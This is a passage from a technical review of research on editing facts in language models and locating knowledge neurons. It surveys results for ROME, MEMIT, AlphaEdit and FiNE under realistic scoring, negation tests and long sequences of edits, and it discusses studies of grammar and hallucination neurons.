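Copying the layer numbers reduced both editors' success by more than two thirds, and adjusting for depth recovered most of the loss. Someone who had tried only the copied numbers could easily have blamed the larger model for the drop.

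## Edited models in ordinary use

Most of the scores so far come from easy tests. Often the model only has to rank the new object above the old one, on a prompt much like the one used for the edit. People who use an edited model ask questions in their own words, read the whole answer and expect the model to keep working as edits accumulate. Several research groups have tested the same editing methods under conditions closer to ordinary use.

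### Free answers to real questions

Yang and colleagues, who had earlier counted the single edits that wreck a model, built the QAEdit benchmark for *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The benchmark's 19,249 questions come from three widely used question-answering datasets. Unlike a CounterFact edit, a QAEdit edit teaches the model the right answer to a question it got wrong.

They made single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b with six editors: MEMIT, the corrected version of ROME, FT-M, MEND, GRACE and WISE. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND trains a separate network to produce weight changes. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in an added memory.

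With the scoring that editing studies normally use, about 96% of edits succeeded on average. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer the QAEdit questions freely, the average success rate was 38.5%. QAEdit's new questions explain little of this drop, because the usual scoring gave almost the same average on QAEdit as on the older benchmarks.

Two practices in the usual scoring do most to inflate the results. One QAEdit question asks who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the target answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In an invented case where each word is one token, an edited model starts its answer with "Marie". If it generated the rest freely, it would continue with "Curie" and be wrong. Under teacher forcing, the test replaces "Marie" with "Wilhelm", and from there the model may well predict "Conrad" and then "Röntgen". The usual score is the share of tokens that match the target, so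 this wrong answer would then score two thirds.

The other habit is to cut the output to the length of the target. One edited model answered this question by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which counts as perfect once the test keeps only three words. Another was asked when April Fools' Day ends and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which also passes because the target was "April 1st". Both habits use the right answer to help the model, and a real user doesn't have that answer.

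Yang and colleagues measured each effect on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual scoring) | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| Put "Please answer the question" first | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
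| Have another language model judge the answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

For every editor except GRACE, the largest loss comes from the last step. Some of that loss may have little to do with the edited fact, because a model can fail by repeating the right name without stopping. Llama-3-8b, which has had no instruction training, may be prone to running on even without an edit. The paper gives examples of repetition and of answers that turn wrong, but doesn't count them separately. The prompt also matters a lot. Without the opening instruction, only 20% of FT-M's edits and 48% of ROME's passed when the answer ran to its natural end.

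Results also varied widely between editors around the 38.5% average. On Llama-3-8b, ROME kept an efficacy of 0.877 on CounterFact and 0.691 on QAEdit, and MEMIT did about as well, while GRACE scored 0.008 and 0.018. Across all three models and three benchmarks, ROME and MEMIT edits passed the realistic test between 55% and 89% of the time. That is well short of 96%, but it is a partial success for the two methods whose replication is in question.

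Paraphrases were harder. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8b gave right answers to 49% of CounterFact paraphrases when answering freely. Yoon and colleagues had reported a generalization score of 98.1 for the same model, but they edited a different layer and used the looser 2022 measure.

One contrast from 2022 also appeared in the stricter test. FT-M had the highest efficacy on CounterFact in Llama-3-8b, at 0.916, but its specificity (called locality in these studies) was only 0.138, compared with 0.845 for ROME. ROME was also more specific than FT-M in the other two models. Yang and colleagues did not test GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, so it is unknown whether ROME's edits work better in free answers from the models it was designed on.

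### Negated sentences and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, kept the questions short but changed their meaning. They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used each method to write 2,000 facts in batches of 100.

One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers then prompt the model with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" and count how often it still answers "English". They also make the edit with the sentence "… is not English" and test with "… is". The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edit's target after MEMIT edits. If the edits worked and the model handled negation correctly, it would score high in the first column and low in the other two.

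| Dataset | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| WikiData-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The other methods gave similar results. On negated CounterFact prompts, the nine methods produced the target 67% to 77% of the time in Llama-3 and 52% to 75% in Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits tie the subject to a word instead of adding a fact. They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give a wrong label that the attacker chose.

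The way these editors work explains part of the result. MEMIT's key comes from the last token of the subject, which the model processes before "is" or "is not", so the key is the same in both sentences. The later layers could still take "not" into account, but the search for the target vector never includes a prompt for which "English" would be the wrong answer, so it does not favour vectors that allow this.

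The inference from negation also depends on how the unedited models handle negated prompts, which Liu and colleagues do not report. Suppose unedited Llama-3 completes both "is" and "is not" with "French" because negation has little effect on its output. An edit that replaced "French" with "English" wherever the model used it would then produce exactly the pattern in the table, and the error would come from the original model rather than the edit. If the unedited model instead avoided "French" after "is not", the edit would have broken the model's handling of negation. Running the same negated prompts on the unedited models and counting how often they give the original answer would distinguish the two cases.

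WikiData-CounterFact is an exception to the paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Edited versions of Llama-3 gave the target answer for only 4% to 8% of its negated prompts, and edited versions of Qwen2.5 did so for 2% to 15%. So the edited models don't always ignore "not". But the methods also did worst on this dataset's ordinary prompts, and exact-match scoring misses part of the effect. After MEMIT edits to Llama-3, the new answer was still more probable than the old one on 80% of the dataset's negated prompts.

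The true-or-false test has a better baseline. Liu and colleagues told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They left out statements the model called true both before and after the edit, so the score mostly counts how often an edit changed the model's answer from "false" to "true".

On CounterFact, MEMIT scored 64.6% on this test in Llama-3 and 37.3% in Qwen2.5, although its efficacy was above 93% in both. AlphaEdit scored 76.5% and 31.2% in the same two models. MQuAKE was harder, and no method scored above 34% on it in Llama-3. These edits therefore carry over to a question whose answer is a different word, but much less reliably than one would expect from the efficacy scores. This is stronger evidence than the negation test that an edited model does not fully "know" the new fact in the ordinary sense of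 the word. None of these studies ran either test on GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, and models without instruction training might not follow the true-or-false instructions at all.

### A thousand edits in a row

Facts change continually, so a model in use would need edits one after another. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence to each model, then tested all the edits by having the model answer questions freely.

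| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1% | 45.4% | 22.9% |
| WISE | 19.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The average for all the methods, including FT-M, is 9.3%. The paper's text mistakenly gives this as the average without FT-M, which is about 3%. FT-M's edits lasted best, but its specificity was 0.072 in Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.004 in Llama-3-8b, so the edited models lost nearly all of their right answers to other questions.

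With teacher forcing and truncation, ROME still scored only 3% to 11% and MEMIT at most 6%, so strict scoring did not cause this collapse. No editor reached 30% for 1,000 edits, even with larger batches. In a smaller experiment, MEMIT wrote 100 facts into Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20. Efficacy on the first batch was high at first but fell quickly as later batches were added, and the later batches had lower efficacy from the start.

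More recent tests on Llama give similar results. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* measures ROME's efficacy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at eight checkpoints as edits accumulate. The first four scores are 0.80, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.02, and efficacy does not recover in the last four. The other methods in that comparison also decline eventually, though at different times. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* reports scores of zero for ROME and MEMIT after 4,000 edits on both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

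In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) ran existing editors on sequences of 839 CounterFact, 1,266 KnowEdit and 1,301 zsRE edits, and scored them by exact match. ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on CounterFact in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, ROME's efficacy stayed at about 0.98 on all three benchmarks, and MEMIT's stayed between 0.85 and 0.95. But ROME's specificity in Qwen3-8B was at most 0.20, so at least four in five out-of-scope answers had changed. Judged by efficacy alone, ROME would have appeared to handle long sequences of edits in this model.

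The usual specificity test can miss damage too. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that three of five combinations of model and editor fell to about chance (25%) on MMLU after 1,000 edits. With MEMIT, Mistral fell to 24.3%, while Qwen still scored 60.5%. Throughout, the edits had an efficacy of 1.00 and specificity looked normal. The researchers had estimated MEMIT's matrix C from less text than the published setting requires, which may have contributed to the damage.

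### The same failures in the original GPT models

Long sequences of edits break GPT models too, so none of this shows that ROME failed to transfer from GPT models to Llama. Meng and colleagues had already seen ROME fail on GPT-J within 32 edits. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares old and new models using 1,000 CounterFact edits, which ROME makes one at a time.

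| Model | ROME, new answer is the top prediction | ROME, new answer beats the old one | MEMIT, new answer is the top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1% | 56% | 79% |
| GPT-J | 1% | 57% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 48% | 92% |

ROME failed equally badly on all three. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 40 to about 215,000 in GPT-J and from 31 to about 14,500 in Llama-2-7B. The middle column shows how the 2022 measure can miss such a collapse, since a model that ranks two words at random still scores about 50%.

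The original ROME code was faulty, and tests of corrected versions have given different results. Gupta and colleagues reported an efficacy of 97.9 after 5,000 edits on GPT-J, while Yang and colleagues found that performance collapsed within 1,000 edits on Llama and Mistral. The difference could come from the models or from the scoring, since Gupta and colleagues compared two probabilities and Yang and colleagues scored the words of the answer. Running the corrected code on GPT-J and Llama with the same facts and scoring would show whether the models differ.

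Baghel and colleagues found one clear difference between models when they ran MEMIT repeatedly on the same facts to fix edits that had failed the first time. A single run at default settings had looked safe on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. Four passes raised efficacy in GPT-2 XL from 79% to 99.7%, and a second pass did not harm GPT-J. In Llama-2-7B, a second pass cut efficacy from 91.7% to 14.3% and raised perplexity from 42 to more than 9,000.

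Damage to other facts also appears in GPT-2 XL, and after far fewer edits. In *Beyond Update Counts*, a Meta AI study, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) set separate pass marks for learning an edit, retaining it and leaving unrelated answers alone. The limit for damage to unrelated answers was five percentage points. In all 13 settings tested, ROME passed on learning and retention but exceeded the damage limit.

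The results depended heavily on the benchmark. On CounterFact, MEMIT damaged 2.1% of unrelated answers in GPT-2 XL and passed. ROME damaged 4.6%, with an uncertainty range that crossed the limit. On WikiRecent, a different set of facts, the damage after sequences of four edits was 43 points for MEMIT and 41 for ROME. The high specificity that Meng and colleagues reported in 2022 may therefore be partly due to CounterFact's choice of neighbours, even on the model they used.

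Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the two editors rank the same way in a newer model. MEMIT strengthened the new answers more than ROME did on all three benchmarks in GPT-2 XL, but ROME strengthened them more on all three in Llama-3.2-3B. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT did less damage than ROME on CounterFact and more on the other two benchmarks. That pattern did not recur in Llama, where both editors failed the damage test on every benchmark. The damage therefore transfers more reliably than the ranking, though the sequences were short and the editors ran at only a few strengths.

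### Why long sequences become unstable

MEMIT can write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch but fails when it writes them one by one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain this by how far the edited matrix can move from its original values. (Their group overlaps with the one that ran the negation tests.)

For a single edit with key k and gap r, MEMIT's formula becomes

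W_new = W + r kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)⁻¹

Take the simple case in which C is a number λ times the identity matrix. The size of the change is then

‖r‖ · ‖k‖ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

This is largest when ‖k‖ = √λ, where it equals ‖r‖ / (2√λ). If the gaps are bounded, one edit can therefore move the matrix by at most a fixed amount. But MEMIT keeps no record of earlier edits, so each new edit can move the matrix by up to the same amount again, and the limit on the total movement after t edits is t times as large.

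Some later editors add the keys of all earlier edits to C. The matrix inside the brackets then grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits, so the limit on the t-th change shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The total can grow no faster than

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t

which is about 9.8 after 10,000 edits, compared with 10,000 for the method without a record. For a single batch, the limit doesn't grow at all. A batch adds up all the r kᵀ terms and divides them once by a matrix that has grown just as fast.

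The researchers then derived a sequential method that gives the same result as a batch. With Δ for the total change so far and A for C plus the products k kᵀ of every edit up to and including the new one, each step is

Δ_new = Δ + (r − Δk) kᵀ A⁻¹

The keys and gaps come from the unedited model. The term Δk is the effect earlier edits already have on the new key, and subtracting it stops the editor from making the same correction twice.

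These limits describe the worst case, and edits that pull in different directions could partly cancel. They also assume that keys and gaps stay bounded, which the authors acknowledge can fail as the weights grow. This failure may be why models eventually break, since each edit alters the inputs to later layers, which makes the next gaps larger and leads to larger edits.

In experiments with 10,000 single edits, the methods ranked as the theory predicted on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Editors without a record of earlier edits broke down within a few hundred edits, while those with a record lasted for thousands. This is further evidence that the instability comes from the update rule and is not peculiar to newer models. Four add-on methods that shrink or filter each weight change delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

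The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT did much better. In Qwen3-8B, its CounterFact efficacy fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, while MMLU fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Specificity was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, but the results table has no score for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of this low specificity the edits caused. This version of MEMIT matches batch editing exactly only if the layers are edited independently, whereas MEMIT normally adjusts each layer to the changes below it.

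### AlphaEdit and other editors built for long sequences

The best-known attempt to make long sequences safe is *AlphaEdit* (2024). It starts from a sample of keys whose outputs should stay the same, the columns of a matrix K, and multiplies every weight change by a projection matrix P chosen so that PK is close to zero:

(W + ΔP) K ≈ W K

Suppose all the protected keys are multiples of (1, 0). Then P has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and a change ΔP ignores the first coordinate of any key. The output for (1, 0) stays the same whatever Δ is, and an edit to the key (1, 1) depends only on its second coordinate. The output for any key with a nonzero second coordinate can still change. Real keys vary slightly in most directions, so the user has to decide how little variation to treat as none. AlphaEdit also keeps a record of earlier edits.

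Independent tests confirm that AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits than MEMIT, but they differ on how many. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) finds that the original results hold on the models first used, Llama-3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but that they worsen as edits increase to 10,000 and depend on the model's architecture. On Llama-3-8B, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* reports a top CounterFact score of 0.90 for AlphaEdit after 4,000 edits. But in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, AlphaEdit fails on the instruct version of the same model after 2,000 edits made one at a time, losing both efficacy and general ability. Batch size may matter, since Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into that instruct version in just 20 updates of 100 facts each and got an efficacy of 95.6%.

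Even when edits last, they may change the model's other answers. In Li and colleagues' tests on CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 0.98 for efficacy but 0.33 for specificity, which measures how well other answers are preserved, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.82 for efficacy and 0.84 for specificity.

The results on Qwen vary most. In one study cited in the previous section, Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer only 32% of the time after 3,000 edits, while *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* reports a top score of 0.95 for AlphaEdit on the same model after 4,000. A model may also score high on its edits even though editing has ruined it. In the study that used MMLU as a check, Qwen edited with AlphaEdit had a perfect efficacy score of 1.00 but scored 27.5% on MMLU.

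*Moir* identifies one likely cause. AlphaEdit was stable on OLMo2 and Llama-3 for up to 5,000 sequential edits. On Qwen3-8B, scores for school mathematics and programming fell to nearly zero when the researchers used Wikipedia text to estimate which keys to protect, as is usual for editing methods. With *Moir*'s own estimate, the scores stayed close to the unedited model's. The editing method and model were the same in both cases, so at least this failure came from the choice of text and not from where Qwen3 stores facts.

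Li and colleagues' own editor, ALOE, is designed to avoid damage by controlling when an edit acts. It adds a gate for each edit to one MLP layer, so that the edit changes the layer's output only when the hidden state resembles those produced by the edited question. Efficacy was at least 0.955 and specificity at least 0.981 on all three benchmarks for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

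However, generalization was only 0.22 to 0.47. In a sample of 256 CounterFact edits to the Llama-3.1 model, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 (out of 1) on the original questions and 0.06 on paraphrases. The editor preserves other knowledge largely by staying inactive, but it also stays inactive on many questions where a user would want the new answer.

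## Neuron-level findings under controls and on new models

ROME and its successors change whole matrices with millions of weights. Dai and colleagues made the narrower claim that a handful of MLP neurons in BERT express each fact. This claim is easier to test, because researchers can switch off those neurons and check what the model can no longer do. Others have since looked for such neurons in newer models, and for neurons linked to grammar and to hallucination (fluent but false answers).

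### How the original method finds a neuron

Dai and colleagues gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and examined only the neurons at the blank. For each neuron, they raised the activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value w̄ and added up how strongly each step affected P, the probability of the right answer. This technique, integrated gradients, approximates

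score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the gradient of P with respect to the neuron's activation, and α runs from 0 (off) to 1 (normal).

As written, the formula varies one neuron at a time, so the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0). The score is therefore the probability the right answer loses when that one neuron is switched off. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron off (invented figures), the score is 0.15.

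A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording instead of the fact. The researchers therefore used about nine wordings per relation, selected the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum for each wording, and kept those selected for a minimum share of the wordings. This share started at 70%, but they adjusted it for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The well-known figure of about four neurons per fact therefore depends partly on how they set this threshold.

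*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results without the adjustment. With the share fixed at 70%, the average number of neurons in BERT ranged from 0.2 for one relation to 29 for another. The figures for particular relations may be wrong because the relations and the averages are both sorted as text (10.462 comes before 2.008), so the two columns probably no longer match. The range should be unaffected.

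### What the BERT neurons did

Dai and colleagues found that switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, while doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Switching off comparison neurons, chosen by how active they were, lowered it by only 1.5%. The 29% drop is partly a result of how the fact's neurons were selected, because the score favors neurons whose removal lowers that probability. Doubling is a more independent check because it takes the activation beyond the range the score uses.

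They also tested the neurons on text from the web. Average activation was 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out, and 0.019 when it contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. The neurons may respond to the fact, or they may only be active when the missing word is the right kind of answer. Individual examples suggest that they respond to the fact. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital were much more active on a sentence that called Dublin the capital than on one that called it an iconic destination, although "Dublin" was the missing word in both.

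Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found their early site in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two groups looked at different tokens, although Niu and colleagues treat the results as contradictory. Dai and colleagues looked at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, so their neurons correspond more closely to the late site.

To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the output weights of its neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

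This editor has not worked well on newer models. Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' success rates of 1.7% on CounterFact in GPT-J and 47.9% in T5-XL. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 18.1% for GPT-J, 21.3% for LLaMA-2-7B and 17.1% for LLaMA-3-8B on another set of facts. The unedited models scored 21.5%, 27.0% and 23.1% on the same test, so the edits did not improve the scores.

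### Neurons for singular and plural

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses".

Researchers found one neuron in BERT for plural determiners and one for singular ones. Their search identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for "this" or "that". Switching it off also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included these words.

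Niu and colleagues found that grammar was about as localized as facts on each of their measures. One measure is how similar the pattern of neuron scores is across prompts, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In BERT, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 for agreement between determiners and nouns, and from 0.21 to 0.87 for facts. The neurons for both grammar and facts were mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism may handle both.

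The shared layers are weak evidence for that. The search favors neurons that make one word more likely at the point where the model produces its answer. Neurons near the output can do this directly, whatever the task, so we would expect to find many there even if earlier layers handled grammar and facts quite differently.

The plural neuron also doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly. Switching it off made "scattered" less likely, apparently because "scattered" usually comes before a plural noun, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together.

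Editing BERT's number neurons made "this" about four times as likely and cut the probability of "these" by more than half, but it had little effect on which determiner BERT chose. BERT was still right in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%, the largest drop among the four reported versions of the test. Suppressing neurons had weaker effects in LLaMA-2, where each neuron is a smaller part of the model.

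They also ran causal tracing on grammar in GPT-2 XL. The division between early MLP layers and late attention layers did not hold for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement, the strongest MLP effects came at layers 30 to 35, above the strongest attention effects at around layer 25.

### Does an edit reach the reverse sentence and the synonym?

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME in two ways that go beyond paraphrase. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should give "Canada" a higher probability than "Italy" as the continuation of "Rome is the capital of". After an edit that changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, it should give "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a". The edits succeeded at least 96% of the time on the prompts used to make them, but passed these two tests much less often.

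| Test | Facts | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse of "The capital of X is" | 703 | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| Reverse of "X is the capital of" | 234 | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Occupation instead of field of work | 568 | 52.4% | 58.4% |

The reversal test is somewhat unfair. An edit about Canada doesn't imply that Italy has lost its capital, so a successfully edited model could reasonably still answer "Italy". Failure was also likely because, as Meng and colleagues had noted, a ROME edit works in only one direction. The occupation test avoids both problems because the subject stays the same, yet the new answer won only a little more than half the time.

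These results challenge the claim that the neurons store knowledge more than they challenge the measurement. Niu and colleagues reproduced the neuron search and found units whose activity changes the probability of particular words. But someone who knows that a man works in linguistics also knows that he is a linguist, and the edits often failed to carry over even between statements this closely related. The search also can't identify a neuron as a store of facts, because it gives the same kind of result for a rule about plurals. The MLPs could still store facts, since a memory could hold both facts and grammar.

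### Neurons that change with the wording

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that most wordings of a fact share, which left open how many neurons they discarded. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For each fact, they found the neurons for every wording separately, then calculated a consistency score by dividing the number of neurons that appeared for at least two wordings by the number that appeared for any. If three wordings give the sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}, only A appears more than once, so the score is 1/4.

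They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold, and repeated the analysis with three methods of finding neurons. The table shows the share of facts that were inconsistent under all three methods.

| Threshold | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Chosen automatically from the scores | 53% | 70% | 70% |

Newer models look less consistent under the fixed threshold, but the two LLaMA models look equally consistent under the automatic one. The automatic method divides any set of scores into a high group and a low group, so it would find some "inconsistent" facts in almost any model. The two groups' scores differ significantly, but this adds no support because the researchers used those scores to separate the groups.

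The scores are more convincing than the percentages. Even among the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8B, the average score was only 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the method and threshold. So more than four fifths of the neurons found for a typical fact appeared for only one wording.

Some of this could be noise in the search. To check, Chen and colleagues erased facts by setting the weights of the facts' neurons to zero. If the search had missed some shared neurons, erasing the neurons found for one wording should still affect the other wordings. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B.

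| Neurons erased | Success, same wording | Success, other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those that score steadily across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found with one wording of a fact had almost no effect on the model's answers to other wordings. But for consistent facts, erasure succeeded on other wordings at a rate of 0.30. About two thirds of erasures failed even on the wording used to find the neurons, so the model had other ways to produce the answer.

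Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which neurons to use. To test the role of attention, they weakened the highest-scoring parts of the attention pattern. The neurons for the current wording became much less active and the right answer became less likely, while the neurons for other wordings and random neurons changed little. This difference is more informative than the drop itself, since attention supplies part of the input to the MLPs and some drop was to be expected.

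Their own improved method weakens the case for tying neurons entirely to queries. It scores each neuron by its average across wordings minus a penalty for variation:

score = β₁ · mean − β₂ · standard deviation

The constants β₁ and β₂ weight each part of the score, which is used in the last row of the table. Success on other wordings rises from 0.04 to 0.30 with little damage elsewhere, so even inconsistent facts have some neurons that matter across wordings. The method is a softer version of Dai and colleagues' original filter.

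### Finer edits and what the location adds

The best evidence that neurons are useful editing sites comes from Pan and colleagues' editor, FiNE. It addresses a weakness in ROME, which attaches an edit to the subject's last token and so tends to affect everything about that subject. After ROME changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, LLaMA-2 gave her birthplace as a town in the Czech Republic. CounterFact's neighbour prompts don't test for this because they are about other subjects.

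FiNE scores each neuron at the last token of the prompt by multiplying its activation by the amount its output weights directly raise the score of the answer word. It then optimizes a change to the output weights of the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact in GPT-J. It excludes the last few layers because editing them made the models' writing repetitive.

Pan and colleagues also ran the same editor on random neurons to find out how much the choice of neurons matters. The "other names" column shows how often the edit still worked when the prompt used an alias for the subject. The "other relations" column shows how often other facts about the subject stayed unchanged.

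| Model and editor | Edit success | Other names | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.2% | 74.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-J, FiNE | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-J, FiNE on random neurons | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, FiNE on random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
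| LLaMA-3-8B, FiNE | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, FiNE on random neurons | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

FiNE is far more specific than ROME, but it keeps most of that advantage when it edits randomly chosen neurons. The advantage must therefore come mainly from changing only a few neurons and leaving the rest of the matrix alone. In LLaMA-2, FiNE alters about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

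The chosen neurons outperform random neurons on other names for the subject, but their advantage shrinks from 30 percentage points in GPT-J to 16 in LLaMA-2 and 11 in LLaMA-3. Part of this advantage may come from the layers the chosen neurons are in. When Pan and colleagues restricted the search to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, the chosen neurons scored 73.7% on other names, the same as random neurons from any layer. At layers 15 to 25, they scored 86% to 87%. A fairer comparison would use random neurons from the same layers with similar activation on the prompt.

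It is also doubtful that these neurons hold the fact. For the Indian citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde, the top neuron in LLaMA-3 mainly promotes "Indian", "Indians" and "India". FiNE scores neurons by how strongly they promote the answer word, so this neuron could presumably contribute to any fact whose answer is India. The method finds where the model produces the answer word, which may be far from where it connects Hegde with India.

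The edits also barely raised LLaMA-3's score on questions whose answers should change as a result of the edit, from 21.7% before any edit to 22.4% after FiNE. FiNE is a better editor than ROME in several respects, but much like ROME's, its edits don't amount to knowledge of the new fact.

### Do hallucination neurons transfer?

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons can predict whether it will hallucinate, and that changing the strength of these neurons changes the model's behaviour. They identified these neurons using general-knowledge questions.

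In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the neurons also predict wrong answers in other domains. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six sets of 1,000 questions, on general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and code. For each set, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from neuron activity, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on few neurons. They scored each classifier by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

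The classifiers averaged 0.783 in their own domain and 0.563 in others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but their domains also involve different tasks. The general questions ask for a name or a phrase, the finance set asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the code set asks whether a program has a security flaw. A classifier may therefore fail to transfer because the task has changed rather than the knowledge. Misjudging the tone of a sentence also isn't a hallucination in the usual sense.

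The exceptions fit this explanation. Transfer worked best between law and science, with scores of about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects require structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple-choice. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, far worse than guessing. This could happen if most of the model's mistakes were "yes" answers on code and "no" answers on moral questions. A classifier that detected only the answer would then usually be wrong on the moral questions.

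They also scaled the neurons in three of the models, by factors from 0 to 3. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. At least in this test, the neurons had no measurable influence on errors, even though they could predict them.

### Do they exist?

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, on three sets of open questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time.

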